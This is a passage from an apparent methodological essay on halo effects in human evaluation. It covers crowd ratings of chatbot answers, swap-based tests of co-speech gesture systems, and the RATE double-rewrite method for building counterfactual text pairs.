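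The instruction had some effect. Moving the actor's gestures to the wrong speech lowered their appropriateness rating by 25 points. Raters found System SE less human-like than the older transcript-only system but rated it 9 points higher on appropriateness. Kucherenko and colleagues concluded in 2021 that they had only partly separated the two aspects, which seems fair. A researcher could use such ratings to tell a system with very appropriate gestures from one with very inappropriate gestures, but not to decide whether the best system's gestures had any connection with the speech.

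### Error marks on text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran the equivalent test on chatbot text, using models that are now long out of date. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The responses came from four models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten kinds of error, including refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, stating something false, and misrepresenting what the request contained (which the paper calls "inconsistency"). A different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

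The researchers then predicted the overall scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Six kinds of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while false statements and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four kinds were so rare that the regression gave little information about them.

The weight for false statements depends on how many of them the first group noticed, as well as on how much readers care whether an answer is true, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean that readers hardly care. If most false responses are unmarked, the regression will underestimate how much falsehood counts against a response. Other results from the same paper suggest that the first group missed most of them.

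#### Swapped responses

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for another request. In over 97% of these pairs, raters scored the swapped response below the other one. They also correctly marked the swapped responses as irrelevant and inconsistent more often, but didn't mark them as more repetitive or worse formatted.

However, they marked more of them as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the request. It is as if people doubted that greasing the corners of a loaf tin works because they read the advice under the question about baskets. This happened even though the instructions asked raters to judge each criterion separately where possible, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass for factuality.

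Here poor fit lowered the score for another attribute, so appropriateness can affect the other scores as well as be affected by them. The scores aren't enough to tell whether the swapped responses seemed less true to raters, which would be a failure of perceptual separability, or whether raters became less forgiving, which would be a failure of decisional separability.

#### Confident and cautious answers

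For their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses using models with hidden instructions about tone. The instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use either technical or childlike language. A separate group of raters confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. However, they also tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive, so even these two properties of style were hard to separate.

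Changing a model's tone can also change how many mistakes it makes, so the authors checked 300 of the responses themselves and compared their marks with the crowd's. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a false statement, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the response | Marked by the crowd | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
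| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd ranked the three tones for factuality in the opposite order from the authors. The cautious answers contained fewer false statements, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, yet the crowd trusted them least. In the assertive answers, the crowd marked factual errors at about one eleventh of the authors' rate. Ratings of inconsistency followed a similar pattern. Technical language had no clear effect on the crowd's factuality ratings.

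The authors' figures are rough. The 300 responses were spread over five kinds of instruction, about 60 each, so 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 15 and 7 responses. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain, but I would not base a correction factor on it.

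Overall scores favored confident answers too. They correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, and they rose with length until responses became repetitive. Llama 2, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with the same quality scores. Hosking and colleagues treat this only as preliminary evidence that such training increases confidence faster than quality, because the two models weren't directly comparable.

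### Newer models and expert raters

Later studies have revisited parts of these experiments with newer systems. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They consistently overestimated the model's reliability, according to UC Irvine (2025), and the length of an explanation influenced how much they trusted it. Both results are consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that people judge whether an answer is true partly by how it is written.

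Separate scores for other attributes are similarly influenced by factors besides the attribute being rated. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had been prompted to improve. They preferred the improved versions most strongly for clarity and excitement, but also slightly for authenticity, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people rated medical replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was.

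There is also some evidence that raters can separate attributes. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) had people rate machine translations and summaries on pairs of opposite adjectives, such as simple and complicated. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that vary together, found four factors for each type of text. A pure halo would produce only one. But the researchers had first removed several adjective pairs that belonged to more than one factor. Raters are most likely to have blended attributes on those pairs, so the clear separation between factors is partly a result of removing them.

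Trained specialists are an obvious alternative to crowdworkers, and they do notice different things. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers scored the components of empathetic replies higher than experts did, and the median agreement between the two groups was only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But specialists miss a lot when checking is laborious. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level experts to verify claims in AI-written research reports in their own specialties, and warned them that hidden tests would affect their pay. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one expert in ten set out to check the citations in a system's answers; the rest came across wrong ones by accident. The last two studies show that experts often lack the firm knowledge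 of the facts that would protect them from being misled by polish. Neither study varied style, so they don't show that polish did mislead the experts.

Crowdworkers can also mark errors that aren't there, the opposite of the mistake Hosking and colleagues found. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers highlighted errors in short summaries, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the highlights and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a statement in a long source text marked it as false. In both studies, the raters probably replaced a tedious check with an easier judgment.

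### Training, examples and separate groups

Hosking and colleagues suggest more precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained pool of raters. These are sensible, but there is little evidence that they remove a halo effect, and some of it measures the wrong thing. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, annotators were told to focus on substance, and their written reasons were then classified. Style appeared in 5.9% of them, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidance worked. That count excludes verbosity and clarity, because the dataset treats those as quality attributes in their own right. In its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31.2% of the written reasons contained a word associated with verbosity. People who are swayed by a confident tone are also unlikely to give it as their reason.

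Expert review has a similar difficulty. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), raters scored how human-like a voice in a recorded conversation was on 18 dimensions, with instructions to judge each one independently. Three experts then revised 29.44% of the scores, by about two points on a five-point scale. These corrections were substantial, but the experts knew which voices were human, which could create another halo effect.

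Giving each question to a different group of raters keeps one question from affecting the answers to another. Hosking and colleagues found that raters' overall scores followed specific errors more closely when the raters had just looked for those errors. Researchers who want an overall score unaffected by the error checklist should therefore collect it from people who haven't seen the checklist. Separate groups can't prevent the halo effect, though. The GENEA studies asked about human-likeness and appropriateness separately, but the people rating appropriateness could still see how natural the motion looked.

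Replacing human raters with language models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, adding a sentence that said a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted a language model's ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared human and AI reviews of feedback to students. The human scores for different attributes tended to rise together, while the AI scores were almost uncorrelated. This doesn't show that the AI separated the attributes better, because random scores would also be uncorrelated.

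Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, devised a sharper test. They separate texts with similar human scores across attributes from texts whose scores differ widely, such as a fluent summary full of mistakes. A judge that mixes attributes will agree less with the human scores on the second set. When three AI judges rated the factual consistency of news summaries after writing out their reasoning, their correlation with the human scores differed between the two sets by 0.12 to 0.22. When the same models split each summary into small claims and checked each claim against the article, the difference fell to about 0.06 or less. The test uses the human scores as the correct answers, so it can't detect a halo that people and models share.

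The result suggests asking human raters more specific questions. Raters are less likely to rely on a general impression when asked "Does the article support this claim?" than when asked "How accurate is this summary?" For relevance, researchers can similarly list what the baker needs to know and ask whether each item is present. This takes longer, and a list made in advance may omit something that a good answer would include.

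Scores for separate attributes are still useful for finding a system's weak points. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) ranked models on individual attributes of their written explanations. The rankings mostly agreed with people's overall preferences, but on one set of questions GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy. A developer can act on that result without knowing exactly how much the halo effect influenced each score. A claim that one system is *more appropriate* than another needs stronger evidence if that system is also more polished. At a minimum, the study can include some swapped responses and report how much scores changed when they should have stayed constant.

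## Holding surface quality fixed by swapping contexts

In the 2020 gesture challenge, raters judged an actor's gestures more appropriate than any system's, even when the actor's gestures were paired with the wrong speech. For every system in the 2022 challenge, raters heard a passage of speech and saw two of that system's animations, one generated for that passage and one for another. They then chose the animation that fitted the speech better. Two animations from the same system are about equally polished, so a preference for the matched one should mostly reflect its fit.

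### One speech, two motions

Kucherenko and colleagues collected entries from ten teams in two tiers, one in which the figure's whole body moved and one in which only its upper body did. They chose 48 passages from recorded conversations, lasting 9.5 seconds on average. For each system, and for the motion capture of the original speakers, they prepared the comparisons in four steps:

1. They took the motion that belonged to each of the 48 passages.
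2. They shuffled the motions among the passages so that none stayed with its own speech.
3. For each passage, they made two videos with the same audio. One showed the passage's own motion. The other showed the motion from the shuffle, with its end point moved to give the right length.
4. They showed the two videos side by side, in random order, and asked which character's motion best matched the speech in rhythm, intonation and meaning. Raters could pick either video or answer "They are equal".

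Each motion therefore appears twice, once matched and once mismatched. A system's score is the share of votes for the matched motion, counting each tie as half a vote. A system that ignores the speech should score 50%, because its matched motion fits the speech no better than its mismatched one. In separate studies, people rated silent clips for human-likeness from 0 to 100.

The appropriateness studies collected almost 20,000 votes. The table shows the natural motion and a selection of the systems under their anonymous labels.

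| Source of the motion | Human-likeness (median) | Votes for matched | Ties | Votes for mismatched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full body: natural | 70 | 590 | 138 | 163 | 74.0% |
| Full body: FSA | 71 | 393 | 216 | 269 | 57.1% |
| Full body: FSH | 36 | 445 | 166 | 262 | 60.5% |
| Full body: FSD | 34 | 329 | 256 | 302 | 51.5% |
| Upper body: natural | 63 | 691 | 107 | 189 | 75.4% |
| Upper body: USQ | 69 | 504 | 182 | 310 | 59.7% |
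| Upper body: USL | 22 | 282 | 548 | 159 | 56.2% |

Natural motion scored about 75%, while the systems scored between 51.5% and 60.5%. Raters found two systems from the same team, FSA and USQ, more human-like than the motion capture. The team had joined clips of recorded movement that it picked by hand for quality, whereas the motion capture shown to raters included some badly tracked fingers. The team's gestures still fitted the speech much less closely than the speakers' own. Under the 2020 method, raters would probably have given the team's gestures high marks for appropriateness too, because of their polish.

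Kucherenko and colleagues consider 75% a good result for natural motion, although it is only halfway between chance and a perfect score. Both videos show a talking person's movements, and both motions start at the beginning of a phrase, so the wrong one often looks plausible.

The method distinguishes less finely between systems than direct ratings do. On human-likeness, 93 of the 100 possible pairs of conditions differed significantly. On appropriateness, only 23 did, and 19 of those paired natural motion with a system. But because raters compare each system only with itself, researchers can test a new system on the same data without showing raters the old ones again.

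Over half the votes on USL were ties, probably because its figure moved very little, and splitting ties between the two videos pulls its score toward 50%. Among raters who chose a side, 64% chose USL's matched motion, a higher share than for any other system. USL's few movements may have suited the speech fairly well, but viewers usually couldn't tell the two videos apart.

#### The quality that remains

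Two clips from one system need not be equally good. In the bread example, a rating was the sum of four parts:

rating(x, y) = m + a_x + b_y + f_xy

Here *x* is the speech and *y* the motion, so *a* is the appeal of the speech, *b* is the quality of the motion and *f* is the fit between them. Suppose that *y* is the speech's own motion and *z* is the one from the shuffle. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

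rating(x, y) − rating(x, z) = (b_y − b_z) + (f_xy − f_xz)

The appeal of the speech cannot favor either video because both have the same audio. Motion quality can still differ, so raters may prefer a smooth mismatched clip to a jerky matched one. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) mentions this weakness when explaining the method.

Kucherenko and colleagues correlated each clip's average human-likeness rating with how often raters chose that clip as the better fit, whether or not it was matched. The correlation was 0.26 for full-body motion and 0.32 for upper-body motion, compared with 0.51 in the 2020 data.

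These figures probably make the improvement look larger than it was for any single pair of clips. Each vote goes to one of two clips from the same system, so every system's clips win half their votes on average, however human-like they look. Differences between systems therefore dilute the 2022 correlations, whereas in 2020 they could raise the correlation. The design stops a polished system from gaining an advantage over a crude one, but among one system's own clips, human-likeness may influence votes more than correlations of 0.26 or 0.32 suggest.

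Kucherenko and colleagues propose either telling raters to ignore motion quality or pairing clips with similar human-likeness ratings. The 2020 raters had already been told to ignore motion quality, and it was not enough. Pairing clips requires a full set of human-likeness ratings before the appropriateness study can start.

### When the context is another person

*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 14 systems and let raters say whether a video was slightly or clearly better. Each answer was scored from −2 (mismatched clearly better) to 2 (matched clearly better), so random answers would average 0. Natural motion averaged 0.81. The best system averaged 0.39, equivalent to a 62% preference for the matched motion, and two systems did no better than chance.

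The organizers also tested whether a figure's movements suited its conversation partner. A listener may nod when the other person makes a point, for example, and a system can only time that nod if it takes the partner's behavior into account. The organizers chose 29 passages in which the partner was speaking and the recorded listener visibly reacted. Each system generated the listener's motion twice from the listener's own audio, once with the real partner's speech and movements and once with those of a partner from another conversation. Raters saw both versions next to the real partner, with the real audio, so the two videos differed only in how the listener moved, and chose the one better suited to the interaction.

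Three systems scored slightly above chance, with averages between 0.07 and 0.09. One of these was a baseline that used information about the partner. The same baseline without that information scored −0.01, as expected. Natural motion scored 0.63, but that figure isn't comparable with the others because nobody had recorded how the same listener would have reacted to a different partner. The organizers instead took the mismatched motion from another conversation, so it didn't match the listener's own audio either.

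Two systems scored significantly below chance, at −0.09 and −0.21. The system that scored −0.09 had been the best at fitting gestures to its own speech. A lack of fit would lead to a score of 0, so it can't explain scores below chance. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the artificial combinations of listener and partner, the focus on listening or the display of two characters might have contributed.

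Under the formula, differences in motion quality could also explain a score below chance. In the speech test, every motion appears once as matched and once as mismatched, so these differences even out over the whole study. In the partner test, the motions generated for the wrong partner appear only as mismatched. If a system happened to move more naturally in response to the wrong partner, its score would fall below chance. A study that creates new outputs for its mismatched condition should therefore check that they are as good as the matched ones, for instance by having people rate both without sound or a visible partner.

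### One motion, two speeches

Mismatching did not become common practice. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, reviewed 26 gesture-generation papers from leading graphics and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. None used mismatching or any other control for motion quality when measuring how well the gestures fit the speech. They usually repeated the realism study with a different question. The papers also compared only 19 of the 325 possible pairs of systems.

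For their own benchmark, Nagy and colleagues reversed the 2022 design. Both videos in a pair show exactly the same motion. One has the speech that belongs to it and the other has a different passage, and raters choose the video in which the movements fit the speech better. If *w* is the other passage, the difference between the ratings is now

rating(x, y) − rating(w, y) = (a_x − a_w) + (f_xy − f_wy)

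Each pair combines the same motion with two different speeches, so motion quality is equal on both sides. The two sides can differ only in how well the motion fits the speech and in how appealing the speech is.

For example, suppose motion 1 has a quality of 2, motion 2 has a quality of 0, a matched pairing earns a fit bonus of 1, and both speeches are equally appealing.

| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 |
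|---|---|---|
| Motion 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Motion 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The 2022 design compares the numbers in each column. The matched motion wins under speech 1 (3 against 0) but loses under speech 2 (1 against 2). If raters always choose the option with the higher number, the votes split evenly and the system appears to ignore the speech. The later design compares the numbers in each row. Motion 1 is better with its own speech (3 against 2), and so is motion 2 (1 against 0), so the matched version wins every time.

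Real raters are less consistent, so the two designs differ less. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, swapping motions gives an expected score of 61%, the average of 95% for a difference of +3 and 27% for a difference of −1. Swapping speeches gives 73%. When motions are swapped, a system whose clips vary widely in quality would therefore rank below a more even one whose gestures fit the speech just as well.

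The information is kept if raters report how much better one video is. The average of +3 and −1 is +1, which is the fit bonus. But the scale must let people express a difference of 3 as three times a difference of 1. The five options in the 2023 challenge only partly allow this, since "clearly better" has to cover every large difference.

Swapping speeches has no inherent advantage if the speeches differ in appeal. If the motions were equally good and the speeches had appeals of 2 and 0, the result would reverse, and the newer design would split the votes. Nagy and colleagues reduce this risk by using the same speaker's voice in both videos. They also use each passage equally often as matched and as mismatched speech, so an appealing passage helps matched and mismatched videos equally across the study.

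The researchers cover the figure's face with a white mask because the recordings contain no gaze data and the lip movements are inaccurate. The mask also prevents raters from spotting swapped speech by watching the mouth instead of the hands. The face can influence ratings even when the speech isn't swapped. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 131 people gestures on a figure whose face was still, moving, blurred or masked. Participants rated the match between gestures and speech higher when the lips moved and the eyes blinked than when the face was still. They also found the mask more distracting than the blur.

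### What the benchmark found

Nagy and colleagues asked the developers of six published systems to generate gestures for the same recordings. They selected 108 passages of 7 to 12 seconds. In the realism study, raters watched two silent videos and chose the one in which the character gestured more like a real person. The researchers turned those choices into ratings on the chess-style scale that Arena uses. To measure how well the gestures fit the speech, they calculated the share of votes for the matched speech, counting a clear preference twice and a tie as half a win.

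The supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* adds a seventh system, Seamless, and brings the total to 20,000 votes. These are the updated results:

| Source of the motion | Realism (rating) | Fit with speech (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | 1118 | 73.9% |
| Seamless | 1112 | 75.1% |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 49.5% |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 49.1% |
| HoloGest | 1064 | 60.0% |
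| Semantic Gesticulator | 1056 | 57.3% |
| AMUSE | 818 | 51.8% |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 60.9% |

ConvoFusion had the most realistic motion of the original six systems. Its 400-point lead over DiffuseStyleGesture means that raters should find its motion more realistic in about ten of eleven comparisons. But its gestures fitted their own speech no better than a random passage by the same speaker, while the least realistic system had the highest score for fit. A halo effect would have pushed the realism and fit scores toward the same order, so the reversal is good evidence that the benchmark measures two different things.

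The results also contradict what developers had reported. Five of the six original papers reported that their gestures fit the speech about as well as human gestures did, or better. When HoloGest's developers had people rate fit directly on a five-point scale, HoloGest scored 4.47 and DiffuseStyleGesture 3.91. With the motion held constant, the two systems score almost the same. Raters in the earlier study probably rewarded HoloGest's smoother movement.

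Some of the discrepancy may have other causes. Several developers had to retrain or alter their systems for the benchmark's recordings. Semantic Gesticulator, for instance, ran without the component that selects gestures based on the words' meaning, so its 57.3% does not measure the performance of the published version. RAG-Gesture used its component for retrieving meaningful gestures but still scored at chance. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the retrieved gestures may not have suited the speech closely enough, or that the passages offered too few opportunities for meaningful gestures.

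Seamless changes the benchmark's main conclusion. Nagy and colleagues originally found every system far behind human speakers on fit, as both earlier challenges had. Seamless, which its developers trained on a different collection of recorded conversations, matched the motion capture on both measures. Its 1.2-point lead on fit is well within the margin of error. The motion capture is an imperfect standard, though, because it contains recording errors and some actors gesture more expressively than others.

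### Specificity and appropriateness

A swap tests whether an output suits its own context better than another context. This is narrower than testing appropriateness, because an output can be appropriate without being specific to its context. GENEA Workshop's *About the Leaderboard*, which describes the leaderboard that grew out of the challenges, calls the task "motion specificity to speech".

Nagy and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary system whose gestures suit any speech. It would score 50%, the same as a system whose gestures suit no speech, because in both cases changing the speech makes no difference. In the formula, *b* includes any credit a motion gets under every speech, so this general suitability is counted in *b* instead of *f* and can't be distinguished from polish. Similarly, if a chatbot politely refused two dangerous requests in the same words, the refusal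 would be right both times but would get no credit in a swap.

Gestures come fairly close to this case. Human movement has rhythms at several speeds, so a steady beat of the hand can seem to follow many different sentences. ConvoFusion's score of 49.5% means that viewers found its gestures equally suitable for other passages, not that the gestures looked wrong. Real speakers scored about 74% on the same test, so their gestures fit their specific words in a way that ConvoFusion's don't.

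The score also depends only on how much better gestures fit their own speech than another speech. Gestures that fit their own speech well and the other fairly well can get the same score as gestures that fit their own badly and the other even worse. Raters could distinguish Seamless's matched and mismatched videos as easily as those of real people, but its gestures may still fit speech less well than real ones. To find out, researchers would have to show Seamless's gestures and real ones side by side with the sound on, and differences in motion quality would influence the votes again.

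Third, the score depends on which mismatched context is used. Kucherenko and colleagues note that matched and mismatched gestures would be easier to tell apart if some of the mismatched motion came from people who were listening. This would raise scores, but the test would then partly measure whether a system gestures only when it should. Taking the mismatched motion from the same speaker on the same topic would presumably lower scores. A percentage is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of contexts and way of pairing them. Natural motion scored about 74% both in 2022 and in the later benchmark, but that agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different recordings, swapped different things and counted votes differently.

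A single score for fit also combines timing with meaning. Nagy and colleagues asked raters to tick the reasons for each choice, and raters ticked rhythm and timing far more often than any other reason, including content, emotion and emphasis on the right words. About 59% of the passages contained at least one complete gesture related to the meaning of the words, a higher rate than in ordinary speech, so a lack of such gestures does not explain the result. A system could score well by moving on the stressed syllables without expressing anything.

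Researchers who care about meaning may prefer to ask about it directly. In *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation*, Milkin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 101 people score gestures from recent systems on five dimensions, including speech timing and content match. Unlike the swapped designs above, these ratings can reveal a system whose gestures are well timed but convey little. But attractive motion can again raise the ratings for fit, and Milkin and colleagues use the ratings as the standard for automatic measures of gesture quality. An automatic measure tuned to such ratings may reward attractive motion as if it were content match. Researchers could avoid this by combining the two approaches, keeping the motion constant while swapping the speech, and asking about timing in one study and meaning in another.

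#### Quality and fit in perception

The formula assigns a motion the same quality whatever the speech. But Nagy and colleagues write that realism and fit are "not truly separable in human perception", because whether a motion looks natural depends on the situation, and a motion has to look natural enough before it can seem appropriate.

Kucherenko and colleagues muted the clips in their human-likeness studies because the same motion can look different depending on the audio that accompanies it, just as seeing a speaker's face can change which speech sound a listener hears. This effect is less of a problem for the swapped comparison. If a rater rejects a video because the wrong speech makes the gesture look unnatural, the vote still results from the pairing of gesture and speech. However, the rater may have noticed only that something looked odd, without judging how the gesture related to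 the words.

The second half of the claim affects comparisons between systems. Suppose quality multiplies fit instead of adding to it, as picture quality appeared to multiply sound quality in one of the television experiments. Both videos in a pair would still have the same motion quality, but stiff, jerky motion would make the difference between the right and wrong speech less visible. If two systems chose gestures equally well, the smoother one would then score higher for fit. DiffuseStyleGesture had the least realistic motion in the benchmark and still scored as high as any of the original six, so this effect can't have been overwhelming. If it was present, DiffuseStyleGesture's gestures suited the speech better than its score of 60.9% indicates.

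## Building text responses that differ in one respect

The aim is to create a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one response that differ in a single property, so that any consistent difference in people's judgments must come from that property. Nagy and colleagues could swap the speech in a gesture video without changing the motion, because the two are on separate tracks. In a written answer, the facts, tone and length all depend on the same words, so editing one usually changes another.

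### Four ways to make a pair

The easiest method is to have a model answer the same question twice with different style instructions, such as "be formal" and "be casual". Both answers read naturally because nobody has edited them. But the model composes each one from scratch and may include different facts. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that nothing ensures such answers match in other respects. *RMGAP* used instructions about five aspects of style, and the length of a response varied with how tightly structured it was as well as with how concise the model was told to be. The confident and cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment also differed in accuracy.

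Rewriting a finished response keeps more of its content than generating a new one. Rewriting suits properties that run through the whole answer, such as tone or jargon, but the editor also introduces other differences.

A researcher can vary correctness by planting an error. Replacing "rice flour" with "icing sugar" in the advice about the proofing basket makes the advice wrong and leaves its length, tone and layout almost unchanged. Removing a fact works similarly, but it shortens the answer, so the researcher has to trim something unimportant from the other version. Language models have been poor at planting subtle errors. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but didn't help, most came out either correct or obviously wrong. One answer explained that 4/16 equals 1/4 because the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Newer models can probably do better,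 but someone still has to confirm that each planted error is wrong but not absurd.

The fourth method keeps the response the same and changes the prompt. This avoids errors from editing the response, but choosing the second prompt is difficult.

### Rewriting twice

A model that is supposed to change one property of a text tends to tidy the rest. It corrects typos, capitalizes names and adds formatting, so anyone who compares the original with the rewrite is also comparing a rough text with a tidy one. The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, or RATE, deals with this by rewriting the text a second time:

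1. Take a response that has the property, such as a positive tone.
2. Have a model rewrite it without the property and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result so that it has the property again.
4. Compare the two rewrites with each other and set the original aside.

Suppose a response scores *P* with the property and *Q* without it, and let *t* be the contribution of everything else that the model might alter, such as typos:

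score(original) = P + t₀
score(first rewrite) = Q + t₁
score(second rewrite) = P + t₂

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives (P − Q) + (t₀ − t₁), which includes the effect of tidying. Comparing the two rewrites gives (P − Q) + (t₂ − t₁). If the model tidies equally in both directions, t₂ − t₁ averages zero, leaving only the effect of the property.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a property that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had a reward model score the originals and GPT-4o's rewrites. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. Single rewriting gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by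 two points, while RATE gives 0. Across the dataset, the error from single rewriting grew as they added more typos, and RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second test, the scorer was a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose output shouldn't depend on length. Both methods found almost no effect of length. But as the researchers increased the share of positive reviews among the long ones in their sample, the single-rewrite estimate fell below zero, while RATE's didn't change.

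The method can still work when a rewrite changes a fact. To make one review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the changed fact, so it can't explain a difference between them.

#### When the errors don't cancel

RATE assumes that the model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the property is present. The second assumption is the additivity that gloss researchers test for. Typo correction meets the first, because GPT-4o corrects typos whichever direction the rewrite goes. Changing length often doesn't, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The two rewrites then differ in both length and facts. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because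 RATE removes the effects of the rewriter's general habits but not the side effects of the edit itself.

The errors also cancel only on average. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60, and a reward model can score them all, but a study with human raters may have only a hundred pairs, so a few bad ones can matter. Some properties don't apply to every text. When GPT-4o had to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

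Both versions in a RATE pair have been through the rewriter, which limits what researchers can conclude from a study. If the rewriter removes all clumsiness, the study shows how tone or jargon affects people's opinion of well-edited text, and the results may not apply to the rougher text that some systems produce.

### Checking what an edit changed

A *manipulation check* tests that an edit changed the intended property and nothing else that matters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give an example of an answer about the benefits of exercise before and after lengthening. It shows why the check should go claim by claim:

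| Short version | Long version | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves heart health | People "may experience" better heart function | Less certain |
| It strengthens muscles | Resistance training strengthens muscles | Names a kind of exercise |
| It reduces stress | It lowers cortisol, a hormone linked to stress | More technical and more specific |
| (nothing) | Jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day | New advice |

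If raters preferred the long version, they might like its length or find the jogging advice useful. If they preferred the short version, they might dislike length, jargon or hedging. A longer answer must contain more information or more repetition, so no edit changes length alone. A researcher can only choose which to add and report the choice.

#### Shifts in certainty

Changes in certainty are easy to miss because the reworded text still seems to contain every fact. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology report that gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed. A model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease without qualification. If someone had requested the paraphrase to make the report friendlier, the two versions would have differed in diagnosis as well as tone.

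Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences. The models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings and 24% to 38% of the radiology findings. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models from the same companies still changed the certainty of many sentences, although some did so less often.

Explicit instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty reduced the average rate of certainty shifts in scientific findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining shifts raised certainty about as often as they lowered it. These shifts might cancel out over many pairs, but about four pairs in ten would still differ in how sure they sounded.

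These results also bear on RATE, which compares a text rewritten once with a text rewritten twice. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first pass, which fits RATE's assumption fairly well. For radiology findings, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In a text like that, the second rewrite would tend to sound more certain than the first, whatever property the researcher meant to vary. A researcher could instead make two separate rewrites of the original, one with the property and one without it, so that each goes through the model once, but the model might exaggerate a property that the text already has.

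#### Blind ratings and length

To test whether an edit was strong enough to notice, a researcher can ask people who don't know how the versions differ to pick the one with more of the property. Claim-by-claim comparison doesn't test this. Belem and colleagues collected such judgments about certainty from 129 people, using 240 pairs of texts. The raters agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a check on a subtle property needs many ratings per pair. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the average human judgment better than the typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. Belem and colleagues gave the model each pair in both orders and treated contradictory answers as a tie. A researcher could use such a model to screen all the pairs and have people check a sample.

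The same raters can also answer questions about properties that were meant to stay constant. For example, Hosking and colleagues' raters found simply worded answers less assertive, which the researchers would have missed if they had asked only about simplicity.

Researchers should check length even when it isn't the property of interest, because edits such as removing hedges or adding flattery also change it. They can discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than a set percentage, or tell the rewriter to keep the length constant, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for vagueness. Researchers shouldn't pad the shorter version with new facts.

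### People and models judging the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build pairs for five properties: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They collected human judgments of 100 pairs for each property. The questions for the length, structure and jargon pairs came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that expressed an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers.

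Three people judged each pair and could answer "tie", and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the properties. The authors, who knew the hypothesis, judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

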